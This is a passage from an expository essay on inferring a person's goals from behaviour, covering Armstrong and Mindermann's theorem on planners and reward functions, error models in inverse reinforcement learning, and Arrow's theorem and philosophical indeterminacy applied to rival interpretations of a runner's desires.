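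| Wants to do whatever she does | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Takes the higher reward |

How a friend should help her depends on which interpretation is correct. On wet mornings, he should let her sleep if she is rational but wake her if she is weak-willed. On the double negation, she wants to run in the rain and stay in bed when it is dry, but always does the opposite, so he should get her up on wet mornings and stop her from running on dry ones. If she is indifferent, nothing he does can help or harm her. On the last interpretation, he should make sure that she never changes her habits.

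Armstrong and Mindermann call the last two interpretations, and the double negation of the last one, degenerate. In all three, either the planner or the reward function is just a copy of the behaviour or its reverse, and the other component contributes almost nothing.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

The central theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is to pair the reward function with a planner that ignores rewards and always outputs the observed behaviour. For example, a reward function on which the runner hates running in all weathers can be paired with a planner that outputs what she actually does.

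This ambiguity is worse than the ones researchers already knew about. The arbitrary scale of utility is harmless, and other ambiguities disappear if an interpreter can watch a rational agent in enough different environments. But if the interpreter doesn't know how rational the agent is, every reward function can still explain the agent's behaviour in each new environment.

Prior probabilities show where an interpreter's confidence comes from, but they don't remove the problem. Suppose the neighbour considers only the rational interpretation and its double negation, and thinks the first is 99 times as likely. Both predict her behaviour perfectly, so the odds stay at 99 to 1 however many mornings he watches her. He is confident that she enjoys dry runs only because he assumed from the start that people rarely choose what they like least.

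Armstrong and Mindermann also give a bound on how badly a helper could do. The regret of a course of action is the reward that the best course would have earned minus the reward that this one earns. Whatever course the helper follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the greatest regret possible:

max over *R* of Reg(π, *R*) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and *R* of Reg(π′, *R*).

Here π is the helper's course of action, and π′ ranges over every course he could have followed. Suppose he has to choose one of two options for the runner, each worth between −1 and 1 to her. If he simply picks one, the worst case is that it is worth −1 and the other is worth 1, which gives a regret of 2. If he tosses a fair coin, his expected reward in that case is 0, so his regret is 1, and no strategy can guarantee less.

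The bound describes the worst case. It doesn't imply that the helper will usually do badly, since the reward functions for which he would do so may be very unlikely. When Armstrong and Mindermann submitted the paper to NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in 2018, a reviewer pointed out that Tom Everitt and colleagues had already proved the same theorem in 2017. The reviewer thought the important contribution was the argument about simplicity.

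### Why the odd interpretations are short

A preference for simple hypotheses normally overcomes results like this one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function, which is the most general form of description length.

Suppose that the shortest program for any pair of planner and reward function that fits a certain person's behaviour is a million bits long. A programmer can extend it to run the planner on the reward function, which produces the behaviour. A few more lines can then define a planner that ignores rewards and produces the same behaviour, together with a reward function that is always zero. If the additions take 100 bits, this indifferent interpretation takes at most 1,000,100 bits. A few lines could instead define a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the behaviour program outputs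 and 0 to everything else, and a planner that chooses whatever has the highest reward.

No pair of planner and reward function can be much shorter than the behaviour itself, because running the planner on the reward function produces the behaviour. The degenerate pairs are therefore close to the minimum length. Negating both the planner and the reward function also barely changes a pair's length, since it only adds two minus signs.

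Other measures of simplicity don't obviously help. An interpreter might penalise programs that run slowly, but the indifferent planner is as fast as the behaviour program. He might look for the simplest planner or the simplest reward function, but a planner that takes the highest reward is already very simple, and no reward function is simpler than one that is always zero. He might require the two components to be about equally complex. That would exclude the standard degenerate pairs, but it would still allow him to treat the runner as indifferent on dry mornings and as wanting to do whatever she does on wet ones.

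### What is proved and what is conjectured

The theorem that any goal fits has a full proof, but the results about short programs hold only for a "reasonable" programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann define this as a language in which the steps above add at most a small number of bits, *c*. Without that condition, somebody could repeat the trick with the word "heavy" and invent a language in which the single character 0 stands for the correct account of the runner. There is no agreed definition that excludes such languages, but anyone inventing such a language would already need to know the correct account.

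Interpretations close to the minimum length can still differ greatly in probability, because 100 extra bits make an interpretation 2¹⁰⁰ times less likely before any behaviour is observed. If the correct interpretation were the shortest, an interpreter who preferred short programs would strongly favour it over the indifferent one. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need the correct interpretation to be longer than the degenerate ones. They conjecture that it is, and offer three considerations in support.

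One reason simplicity alone does not separate goals from errors is that human irrationality is complicated. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner and reward function would have to imply the size of this bias for each person and product. The degenerate planner-reward pairs contain no such detail, because each treats all choices as perfect or all choices as equally bad.

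Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that judgements about rationality depend on who makes them. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais choices. Those people disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Philosophers and economists have also long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour and haven't found one.

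The NeurIPS reviewer called the assumption strong and asked for better support, but found the explanation convincing after reading the authors' reply. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, later put the point as an inequality,

*H*(*R*, *p*) > *H*(π),

where *H* is entropy, the average number of bits an observer would gain by learning something. If an interpreter knows the runner's behaviour completely but thinks four interpretations equally likely, he still lacks two bits. That is correct, but it doesn't establish the conjecture. Simplicity might supply the missing two bits, if the right interpretation were also the shortest of the four.

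### Would the argument also defeat physics?

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo objected that the argument would apply equally to physics. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, much as an interpreter combines a planner with a reward function. Degenerate pairs are easy to construct here too. The initial conditions could be a void, with a law that the whole history of the universe then happens. Or the initial conditions could be the whole history, with a law that does nothing. Both pairs are about as short as the shortest program for that history. The true laws are complicated, and physicists have searched for centuries without finishing. If physicists can use simplicity to find the laws despite these facts, Kokotajlo argued, the same facts shouldn't prevent an interpreter from using it to find someone's goals.

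Armstrong replied that physicists are trying to predict what happens, which corresponds to working out a person's behaviour. With unlimited data and computing power, physicists would be finished, but an interpreter would still have to divide the behaviour into goals and errors. Kokotajlo answered that physicists also need a division, between laws and initial conditions, because they want to know what would have happened in other circumstances. Suppose someone asks whether any missiles would have flown if a government had posted its nuclear launch codes online. If the law is that the actual history happens, changing the initial conditions makes no difference, so the answer is no.

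Kokotajlo is right that physicists want more than prediction. But physicists can set up many different initial conditions and watch the same laws operate on each, so they soon discover if a proposed law ignores its input. Nobody can give a person new goals while keeping her planner fixed. An experimenter can pay her to care about something new, but he then has to assume that she wants the money.

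The double negation also matters more in psychology than in physics. If physicists reversed the sign of every electric charge and adjusted their equations to match, all their answers about actual and imaginary experiments would stay the same, so they can choose the sign by convention. If an interpreter reverses the sign of the runner's goals and adjusts her planner to match, the predicted behaviour stays the same, but the friend rings the doorbell on the wrong mornings. Simplicity doesn't favour either sign in either case, so the interpreter needs another way to choose.

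Kokotajlo also objects to the conjecture. Human behaviour may be complicated because a complicated planner acts on complicated goals, and the shortest program for the behaviour may work the same way. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the correct pair, because they would contain it plus a few useless lines. To refute this, Armstrong and Mindermann would have to show that the correct pair is longer than it needs to be to generate the behaviour, not just that it is long.

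A standard result about description length is that the shortest program for a pair is about as long as the shortest program for the behaviour plus the number of bits needed to specify the pair once that program is available. Kokotajlo in effect suggested that this number of bits might be almost zero. Armstrong granted that this was possible but thought it needed support, and he took the failure to find a simple route from behaviour to biases as evidence against it. He also said that two bits of instructions could exclude the degenerate pairs, but that others nearly as bad would remain, and that excluding all of those would mean more or less writing out the correct answer by hand.

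The exchange leaves the conjecture open. Whether the shortest program for someone's behaviour contains anything like her goals depends on how brains produce behaviour, and neither side had evidence about that. Kokotajlo himself suspected that simplicity would be insufficient, because the best theory of the brain may have many components, with no obvious way to sort them into goals and errors. The double negation shows that an interpreter needs some assumption besides simplicity, whether or not the conjecture is true.

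### Assumptions that break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann call the extra assumptions normative because they concern what counts as approximately rational behaviour and which goals are likely. People often agree about when someone has made a mistake, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Charity is one of them, and Lewis's requirement that people be near enough to rational rules out interpreting a runner as always doing what she likes least.

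Asking the runner about her goals does not solve the problem by itself, because her answer is more behaviour, and π already includes everything she would say. She might tell her neighbour that she would love to run in the rain but can't face it. He learns something about her goals from this only if he assumes that people usually tell the truth about their goals, which is a reasonable assumption.

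An interpreter can also look at how an agent reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker with Bob and has a full house that only one unlikely hand can beat, but Bob is betting as if he has it. She calls. She may want to win the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to please Bob by letting him win and be judging from his confidence that he will. These goals are opposites. If her decision procedure estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, that would suggest she wants the money. If it estimates them from Bob's manner and calls when they are bad, that would suggest she wants to please him. But the interpreter still has to assume that a variable labelled "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning, and variables in a human brain have no labels.

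### Assuming a model of the errors

Most researchers break the tie by assuming a particular planner. The usual choice is noisy, or Boltzmann, rationality, where the probability of an action is proportional to *e* raised to the power β × value. When β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as β grows, it approaches perfect rationality. In this model, small mistakes are common and large ones are rare.

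The noisy-rationality model fails when mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose a man always buys lunch at the first place he reaches, a stall, although he would value a meal at the restaurant round the corner 3 units more. An interpreter initially thinks it equally likely that the man has this preference and that he likes both places equally. If the interpreter assumes noisy rationality with β = 1, he expects a man who prefers the restaurant to choose the stall only 1/(1 + *e*³), or about 5 per cent, of the time. After one lunch at the stall, the probability he assigns to the true hypothesis falls from 50 per cent to 9 per cent, and after two it falls below 1 per cent, so his observations have moved him away from the truth.

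Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated agents with eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, and tried to infer each agent's rewards from its behaviour. Treating a systematic bias as noise was often much worse than modelling it correctly, and could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. But in many cases an interpreter who assumed the right kind of bias and misjudged its strength still did much better than one who assumed noise. Recognising that an agent was short-sighted also helped, even if the interpreter had the wrong theory of how the agent discounted the future.

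An interpreter who correctly models someone's errors can even learn more about their preferences than rational behaviour would reveal. In one test, Chan and colleagues simulated a driver merging into another lane who had one of four possible attitudes to speed. The interpreter knew how many steps ahead the driver planned.

| Steps planned ahead | Log loss (lower is better) | Equivalent probability given to the true attitude |
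|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever he cared about, so the interpreter could do no better than guess his preferences. If he planned only three or five steps ahead, he would leave the road to overtake when speed mattered enough to him, so his driving showed whether it did.

Noise can be informative for a similar reason. Someone who always picks the better of two options shows which one she prefers but not by how much. If she is noisily rational with β = 1, she picks an option worth 1 unit more about 73 per cent of the time and one worth 2 units more about 88 per cent of the time. But if β were 2, she would pick the option worth 1 unit more about 88 per cent of the time too. The interpreter can infer only the product of β and the difference in value from her choices, just as he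 could infer only the product of the umbrella carrier's credence in rain and her dislike of a soaking. He can't measure the strength of her preference without knowing how error-prone she is.

Chan and colleagues simulated their agents because they couldn't have checked their answers against what real people wanted without assuming a model of people's errors. The simulations therefore measure how much a good error model helps, but don't identify the right one for humans.

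Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that an interpreter who tries to learn an agent's errors and goals together needs some way to constrain one of them. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried two ways in 2019. One was to assume that the agent's planner is close to noisy rationality. The other was to learn the planner from tasks where the goal is already known. For example, an interpreter might study the mistakes people make at chess, where they presumably want to win, and then assume that they make similar mistakes elsewhere. The benefit was very limited, which Shah's team attributed to the brittleness of their neural networks.

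### How much a slightly wrong model costs

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out exactly how far behaviour can depart from an assumed planner before the inferred rewards are wrong by more than a given amount, and concludes that a very small departure can cause a very large error. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that perfect rationality is the most fragile assumption because it tolerates no departure, while noisy rationality tolerates several kinds.

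Suppose the runner runs on 99 dry mornings out of 100. A perfectly rational agent takes two different actions in the same situation only if she values them equally, so an interpreter who assumes perfect rationality has to conclude from the one lapse that she doesn't care whether she runs, despite the 99 runs. On the noisy model, the lapse is an ordinary slip by someone who strongly prefers running.

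More recent work often avoids committing to a single reward function. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) starts from the whole set of reward functions that the evidence allows, and measures how much worse a decision might be because the set has more than one member. This is useful only if some assumption about the agent has already narrowed the set. Without such an assumption, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, the set contains every reward function.

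One such assumption is that apparent mistakes come from sensibly limiting attention. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) models an agent that incurs an attention cost when it gathers information and gathers only as much as is worthwhile. The interpreter observes the agent's choices in several environments and checks whether they satisfy a list of inequalities, which hold if and only if the choices are consistent with this account. If they hold, the interpreter can infer ranges of possible utilities and attention costs. This model is fairly charitable, since someone who overlooks a better option may have had good reason not to look for it.

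In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) consider several people who pursue the same goal with different degrees of skill. They set in advance a limit on how far each person falls short of the best possible result, but assume nothing about why. Suppose there are three routes to work, with rewards that add up to 1. One driver takes route A and is at most 0.1 below the best, while another takes route B and is at most 0.2 below it. Rewards of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for routes A, B and C are then impossible, because the second driver would be 0.5 below the best. Adding a driver can shrink the set of possible rewards but never enlarge it, and Kim and colleagues prove that with enough variety among the drivers it can shrink to the right set, even if none of them is close to perfect.

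However, equal rewards for all three routes pass every such test, because no driver can fall short when every route is equally good. Kim and colleagues therefore need further conditions to exclude equal rewards, which resemble the indifferent interpretation. Someone also has to set the limit on each driver's shortfall, and a limit that is too strict can exclude the true rewards.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies an error model to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's choices between possible answers. The method estimates how rational a person probably was when making each choice, and weights the choice accordingly. The results then depend on that estimate, and the choices of a person with unusual tastes might get less weight because they look like the result of a bias.

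### Agents who are still learning

People also make mistakes because they haven't yet found out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) compares two assumptions about such a person. Under the weaker one, her average shortfall from the best option eventually disappears. An observer can then predict her favourite quite well by guessing whatever she chose last, but he can't reliably learn how much she values the other options. If she tries several sports and settles on tennis, she may have liked swimming almost as much or hated it.

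The stronger assumption is that her choices are noisily rational, with a known β, and that her estimates of the rewards become accurate over time. An observer who assumes this can recover the values themselves from how often she chooses each sport. He may see the same record as the first observer, and he learns more from it only because he has assumed more about her mistakes.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider someone whose errors affect what she learns. A user repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail, and picks each one with a probability equal to her belief that it is the best. Suppose she notices every success but mistakes half of all failures for successes. An option that succeeds 40 per cent of the time then seems to her to succeed 70 per cent of the time (0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6). She behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option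 really succeeds 70 per cent of the time, so an observer who sees only choices can never tell the two apart. In simulations of up to 800 choices, every classifier that Biechy and colleagues tried was right about 50 per cent of the time, the same as guessing.

A different bias was easier to detect, in which a user discounts failures more heavily the more confident she already is. If an experimenter makes her favourite option fail repeatedly, an unbiased user soon gives it up, while a biased one keeps choosing it. Forced failures separated the two kinds of user with 90 per cent reliability in 16 rounds when the experimenter also dictated the user's choices, and in 27 rounds when she chose for herself. But forced failures reveal nothing about a user who overlooks some successes and always recognises a failure.

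Even where the test works, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies. Forcing failures shows what the user does in an unusual situation, which the interpreter in the theorem already knows. The test identifies the bias here because Biechy and colleagues allow only two kinds of user and specify beforehand how each learns. A real person might stick with a failing option out of habit or loyalty, and Biechy and colleagues accept that 16 failures in a row would drive most people away.

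## Handling interpretations that do equally well

An interpreter who has made sensible assumptions about errors and gathered all the evidence he can may still have several interpretations left. They may do equally well on every criterion. Or each may be better than the others in one respect, in which case he needs a way to combine the criteria.

### When charity, fit and simplicity disagree

Suppose the runner's neighbour is considering three explanations of her missed runs:

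- X: She dislikes running in the rain or with a sore heel, and always does what she most wants.
- Y: She dislikes running in the rain, and also sleeps through her alarm after late nights and on dark mornings.
- Z: She wants to run every day, but often can't get herself up when it is dark.

Interpretation X attributes no errors to the agent, Y attributes some, and Z treats every missed run as an error, so they rank X, Y, Z from most to least charitable. Suppose Y accounts for the most missed runs and X for the fewest. They then rank Y, Z, X from best to worst fit. Z adds one assumption to her wish to run, X adds two, and Y adds three, so they rank Z, X, Y from most to least simple.

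The neighbour could compare the interpretations two at a time and prefer whichever does better on most of the three criteria. X ranks above Y on charity and simplicity, Y ranks above Z on charity and fit, and Z ranks above X on fit and simplicity. The majorities form a cycle, like Maurice's preferences about his holiday, so no interpretation is best. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same problem for voters in 1785.

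Awarding points doesn't help much. If an interpretation gets 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second, all three score 3. Points can also move one interpretation ahead of another when their order on every criterion is unchanged. Suppose the neighbour discovers that Z fits worse than X, so that the order for fit becomes YXZ. X now has 4 points, while Y still has 3.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every method of this kind has some such fault. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, applied his theorem to scientific theories by treating each criterion as a voter. For interpretations, Arrow's four conditions are:

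- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule gives a ranking whatever orders the criteria produce.
- **Weak Pareto:** if one interpretation is better than another on every criterion, the rule ranks it higher.
- **Independence:** how the rule ranks two interpretations depends only on how those two compare on each criterion.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single criterion decides every comparison in which it favours one side.

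Arrow's theorem is that with three or more options, no rule can combine the separate rankings into one consistent overall ranking and meet all four conditions. Majority voting meets the conditions but can produce a cycle, and adding up points for each rank violates independence.

Hattiangadi (2014), in *The Impossibility of Radical Interpretation*, uses Arrow's theorem to argue against the idea that an all-knowing interpreter could work out what someone believes and wants. No single criterion is enough. Charity alone fails, for example, because nobody is perfectly rational, so there is always an interpretation more charitable than the correct one. The interpreter therefore has to combine the criteria, and the theorem implies that there is no acceptable general rule for doing so. Hattiangadi (2020), in *Radical Interpretation and The Aggregation Problem*, concludes that Lewis's argument fails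 to show that the physical facts settle the mental ones.

Giving up non-dictatorship is not an attractive solution. An interpreter who put fit first would overfit, as Okasha points out about scientists with noisy data. If he put charity first, he would excuse every mistake by inventing a desire that explains it, and if he put simplicity first, he might conclude that the runner wants nothing.

Another option is to identify only the best interpretation instead of ranking them all. Hedden and Nebel (2024) note in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* that this is all an interpretationist needs. But Okasha reports that similar impossibility results hold if the choice of the best interpretation must meet some reasonable conditions.

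The condition of unrestricted domain looks weaker. In *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, Morreau (2013) observes that new data can change how well a theory fits but not how simple it is, so many combinations of rankings can never occur. With seven theories and two criteria, an unrestricted domain contains over 2.2 billion combinations, while Morreau's small model of science allows at most 511. The domain is restricted in the same way for interpretations, since Z will be simpler than Y whatever the runner does tomorrow.

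Restricting the domain helps only if it excludes the combinations that cause trouble. *Beyond Arrow* (2026), which treats the metrics in a machine learning benchmark as voters, relies on a condition that the economist Amartya Sen published in 1966. With an odd number of voters and no ties, majorities can't form a cycle if every set of three options contains one that no voter ranks first, that no voter ranks second, or that no voter ranks last. X, Y and Z fail this test because each comes first, second and last once. Morreau also proves a version of Arrow's theorem that needs far less variety than the original, and Hattiangadi's argument needs only the original or some variant to apply.

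### What a common scale would need

Rankings leave out how much better one interpretation is than another. Sen showed that a rule can avoid the impossibility in Arrow's theorem if it uses scores instead and can compare a gain on one criterion with a loss on another. Measuring each criterion more precisely is not enough without that comparison.

Okasha's examples include Akaike's criterion, which sets each extra parameter against a fixed improvement in fit. Description length does the same for an interpreter, because he can count fit, simplicity and charity all in bits. Suppose the neighbour arrives at these figures, where fewer bits are better:

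| Interpretation | Bits for unlikely errors | Bits for what it leaves unexplained | Bits for its assumptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| Y | 4 | 8 | 12 | 24 |
| Z | 10 | 14 | 4 | 28 |

The columns contain the same three conflicting orders as before, but now Y wins.

The result depends on how unlikely the neighbour thinks errors are. He counts 4 bits for Y's errors, which means he gives them a probability of 1 in 16. Someone who thinks people rarely make such errors might say 1 in 4,096, which is 12 bits. Tripling every figure in the first column in this way gives totals of 28 for X, 32 for Y and 48 for Z, so X wins. Someone who finds the errors entirely unsurprising would count no bits for them, and the totals would be 28, 20 and 18, so Z wins. If *w* is the weight on the first column, Z wins when *w* is below 1/3, Y wins when it is between 1/3 and 2, and X wins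 when it is above 2.

The neighbour can base *w* on his experience of how often people oversleep or give in to temptation, but Lewis's interpreter would first have to know which actions are errors, and that is part of what he is trying to find out. Lewis could reply that commonsense psychology already includes a rough idea of how reliable people are. But Elliott stresses that Lewis didn't think commonsense psychology was precise. If it implies only that *w* is between 1 and 3, it excludes Z and leaves both X and Y.

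Okasha similarly concludes that, in science, scoring theories on a common scale replaces the problem of having no acceptable rule for choosing between them with the problem of having many. Thomas Kuhn thought scientists face the second problem. Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, shows that even rough grades such as Good and Fair are enough to avoid Arrow's impossibility result, provided that every criterion uses the same grades. Infinitely many rules then meet the basic conditions. Boyer-Kassem favours the one that compares median grades, because a single mistaken grade affects it less. An interpreter would still have to explain why a Good for charity is worth the same as a Good for fit.

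Hedden and Nebel doubt that such comparisons usually make sense, and liken them to asking whether someone is more courageous than she is honest. They also discuss a harder case, in which the criteria have different kinds of scale. An interpreter might only be able to rank interpretations by charity, for example, while fit is measured in bits. A theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya implies that, under conditions much like Arrow's, the overall ranking must depend only on the criteria with one kind of scale. Hedden and Nebel argue that the theorem relies on too narrow a view of measurement, so a ranking that uses all the criteria may be possible, but they don't propose a way of producing one.

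Hattiangadi's argument therefore works against an interpreter who has only rankings. The better objection to an interpreter who has scores is that nothing seems to determine exactly how to weigh those scores against each other. This leaves a group of acceptable interpretations, though the group may be small.

### Whether to ring the doorbell

Suppose only two interpretations of the runner remain. In both, she loves running on dry mornings, wants to finish a race in the spring and will stay in bed when it rains unless somebody fetches her. They differ on what she wants on wet mornings. If a friend asks her the evening before, she tells him to ring the bell whatever the weather, but if he rings and it is raining, she tells him to go away.

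On the first interpretation, she would rather stay in bed when it rains, and in the evening she forgets how much she hates getting wet. On the second, she wants to run even in the rain, but in the morning the warm bed tempts her to stay. Each interpretation treats half of what she says as a mistake. The friend standing outside in the rain has to decide whether to ring. If a morning in bed is worth 0 and a dry run 0.8, a wet run is worth −0.4 on the first interpretation and 0.8 on the second.

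In *Word and Object*, Quine argued that two ways of translating a language could both fit everything its speakers are disposed to say and still conflict, and that no further fact would make one of them right. More evidence could cure ordinary ignorance, but it could not settle this choice. On this view, if two interpretations of the runner fit all the facts about her behaviour, neither is the right one, and the friend can stop looking and use whichever he finds convenient.

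This advice is hard to accept if she has a definite desire. *Radical interpretation and decision theory* assumes that people often do, and argues that an interpretation should then be no vaguer than the person. The advice also doesn't help the friend much, since the convenient choice for someone getting wet is to go home.

Davidson was less troubled by leftover interpretations, because he thought they were like the Fahrenheit and Centigrade scales. A reading of 30 °C always converts to 86 °F, whatever the thermometer is measuring, and whether a pond will freeze doesn't depend on which scale is used. If the two interpretations of the runner are related in this way, the friend doesn't need to worry about which one to use.

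He can check by trying to translate one interpretation into the other, as Elliott did with rival decision theories. To turn the second into the first, he would have to leave 0.8 unchanged when it is the value of a dry run but replace it with −0.4 when it is the value of a wet one, and no conversion formula does that. The interpretations also differ on whether ringing the bell does her a favour.

Some of the freedom that the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem leaves fails the same test. In the earlier example about tomorrow's weather, sun and rain had equal credences on one interpretation and unequal credences on the other, and no conversion formula could turn equal credences into unequal ones. Davidson relied on this theorem, so his comparison with temperature covers only part of what his method leaves open. The philosophers William Child and Ian Hacking have also doubted that the indeterminacy in his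 theory is as superficial as he suggested.

According to *Interpretivism and norms* (Curry, 2018), Davidson thought that two interpretations that truly disagree can't make a person equally intelligible, so one interpreter must be mistaken, but Dennett allowed that there might be no fact to decide between them. On Davidson's view, an interpreter should keep looking for a reason to prefer one interpretation. That is good advice while there is more to find out, but it gives no reason to think that one of two conflicting interpretations is always better.

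Lewis's view depends on whether the person's desires are definite. He accepted that some people's desires are indeterminate, such as those of a compulsive thief whose desires are confused. A good interpretation of the thief should be indeterminate too. Elliott adds that Lewis expected commonsense psychology to give no definite answer in unusual cases, because people have no reason to settle in advance puzzles that rarely come up. But if a person's desires are definite and several interpretations remain, Lewis concluded that philosophers haven't yet found all the constraints on interpretation.

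For the friend, this means finding out whether she is torn. If she keeps arguing with herself about running in the rain, he can say that it is indeterminate whether she wants to. If she seems settled, he should assume that he has overlooked some principle that would decide the matter.

The danger is that an interpreter can always blame a missing constraint, just as the neighbour could always find another special desire. Hattiangadi objects that a further constraint only adds another ranking to combine with the rest, and Arrow's theorem applies however many rankings there are. This shows that new constraints won't produce a general rule, but one could still settle a particular case. For instance, an interpreter who learned that people usually predict their own feelings badly the evening before would have a reason to trust what the runner says in the morning.

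Curry would accept both interpretations. In his example, a priest and a deacon discuss a parishioner who has told her bible study group that she is not so sure about the resurrection, but who goes to mass every Sunday and recites the creed. The two men agree about everything she does, thinks and feels. The deacon says she doesn't believe in the resurrection, because his model of belief requires accepting the church's teaching without much argument. The priest says she does, because his model gives more weight to taking part in the life of the church. Curry thinks each man is right relative to his own model. He compares them to a person and a bear who see the same raspberry as different shades of red.

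Curry distinguishes this from a difference between temperature scales, since the priest and the deacon pick out different patterns in her behaviour. He is writing about belief, but the same could be true of desire. The friend may think that what a person wants depends mainly on what she plans and approves of, while the neighbour thinks it depends mainly on what she chooses at the time. In that case, she wants to run in the rain by the friend's standard but not by the neighbour's.

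*Interpretivism and norms* also suggests how they could stop arguing. The priest and the deacon could describe the parishioner in more detail and agree that she is sceptical but reverent. The friend and the neighbour could agree that the runner plans wet runs gladly and dreads starting them, which is more informative than either "she wants to" or "she doesn't".

The main objection is that what a person wants shouldn't depend on who is asking. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* argues that the correct interpretation of a lion would reflect the lion's interests, not the human interpreter's. It also discusses Robert Williams's worry about circularity: if the runner's desires depend on the friend's point of view, and that point of view consists of beliefs and desires, then the friend's beliefs and desires must depend on somebody else's point of view.

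This objection is serious for a theory of what desires are, but it matters less to two people who already agree on the facts and only need to know what the other means. They still have to decide about the doorbell, and Curry accepts that one of two accurate models can be better for a given purpose.

### How to report what is left open

The most cautious policy is to assert only what every remaining interpretation implies. The friend can say that the runner likes dry runs and wants to finish the race, but nothing about wet runs. Hedden and Nebel describe a similar rule for combining criteria, which ranks one option above another only if the first is at least as good in every respect and better in some. This rule leaves X, Y and Z unranked. How much an interpreter can assert also depends on which interpretations he admits. If he included one on which she wants the opposite of whatever she chooses,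 the remaining interpretations would agree on hardly any of her desires.

He can convey more by reporting a range, such as −0.4 to 0.8 for a wet run. The midpoint, 0.2, is not his best guess, because it would mean she mildly enjoys wet runs, which neither interpretation implies.

Separate ranges can also mislead when beliefs and desires depend on each other. Suppose the interpreter reports that the woman with the umbrella has a credence in rain between 0.1 and 0.5, and a disutility of getting soaked between 3 and 15. Those ranges allow a credence of 0.1 with a disutility of 3, but she would then have left the umbrella at home. The interpreter should instead report the pairs that fit, or the rule that credence times disutility is more than 1.

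If the runner's choices fall into clear groups, he might do better to treat her as divided. Buchak allowed this where there is a natural boundary between the groups, and a night's sleep is a plausible one. If she lays out her shoes and sets two alarms every evening, and switches both off every wet morning, it makes sense to say she has one definite desire in the evening and another in the morning. If her answers vary from one evening to the next with no pattern, treating her as divided explains nothing.

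None of these reports decides whether the friend should ring, so he also has to consider what he needs the interpretation for. The neighbour, who only wants to know whether the path will be empty, can use either one, because both predict that she will stay in bed if nobody fetches her. The friend wants to do what is good for her. If she would rather stay in bed, getting her out costs her 0.4. If she would rather run, leaving her there costs her 0.8. Let *q* be the probability he gives to the second interpretation. Ringing is better on average when

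0.8*q* > 0.4(1 − *q*),

which is true whenever *q* is more than 1/3. If he thinks the two equally likely, he should ring.

The calculation assumes that a dry run is worth the same to her on both interpretations, which is reasonable because they agree about dry mornings. It also assumes that there is a fact about which interpretation is right, since otherwise *q* isn't the probability of anything. If Quine is right that there is no such fact, the friend can still compare the worst outcomes and ring, because the most she could lose is 0.4 if he rings and 0.8 if he doesn't. But he would then be choosing a policy, so he should not tell her afterwards that he knew what she really wanted.

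Sometimes nobody has to choose between two interpretations that do equally well. Boyer-Kassem points out that a scientist usually has to decide which theory to work on, but a university can teach two rival theories and a funding body can divide its money between them. Similarly, a running club that doesn't know whether its members like wet runs can put on an indoor session as well as the outdoor run. The friend at the door does have to choose, because they can only ring or go home.

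## Whether nature settles which interpretation is right

The runner's friend had to choose between two fairly sensible interpretations. An interpreter can also invent absurd ones that fit everything a person does, and it is surprisingly hard to explain what makes them wrong.

Suppose a woman buys a loaf of bread every Saturday. The obvious interpretation is that she wants bread. A twisted interpretation is that she wants bread until 2030 and stones afterwards. Both fit every purchase she has made. If she says that she will still want bread in 2035, a defender of the twisted interpretation can reply that by "bread" she means bread until 2030 and stones afterwards. If she buys a freezer with a ten-year guarantee, the defender can add that she expects bakers to switch to stones in 2030 and wants the freezer to store them.

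Anyone could test this version by offering her a loaf and a stone in 2031. Lewis's all-knowing interpreter wouldn't have to wait, because he already knows which she would take. But Lewis's *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) contains a recipe for twisted interpretations that survive even this test. Like the earlier example of Karl's three worlds, it uses possible worlds that differ only in ways that never affect what she perceives or does. In one world, the loaves she eats from 2030 are bread. In another, they are stones that look, taste and nourish exactly like bread. The interpreter can swap the credences and values of these two worlds without changing anything she would ever do:

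| What her loaves are from 2030 | Credence, plain | Value, plain | Credence, twisted | Value, twisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | 0.99 | 10 | 0.01 | −10 |
| Stones exactly like bread | 0.01 | −10 | 0.99 | 10 |

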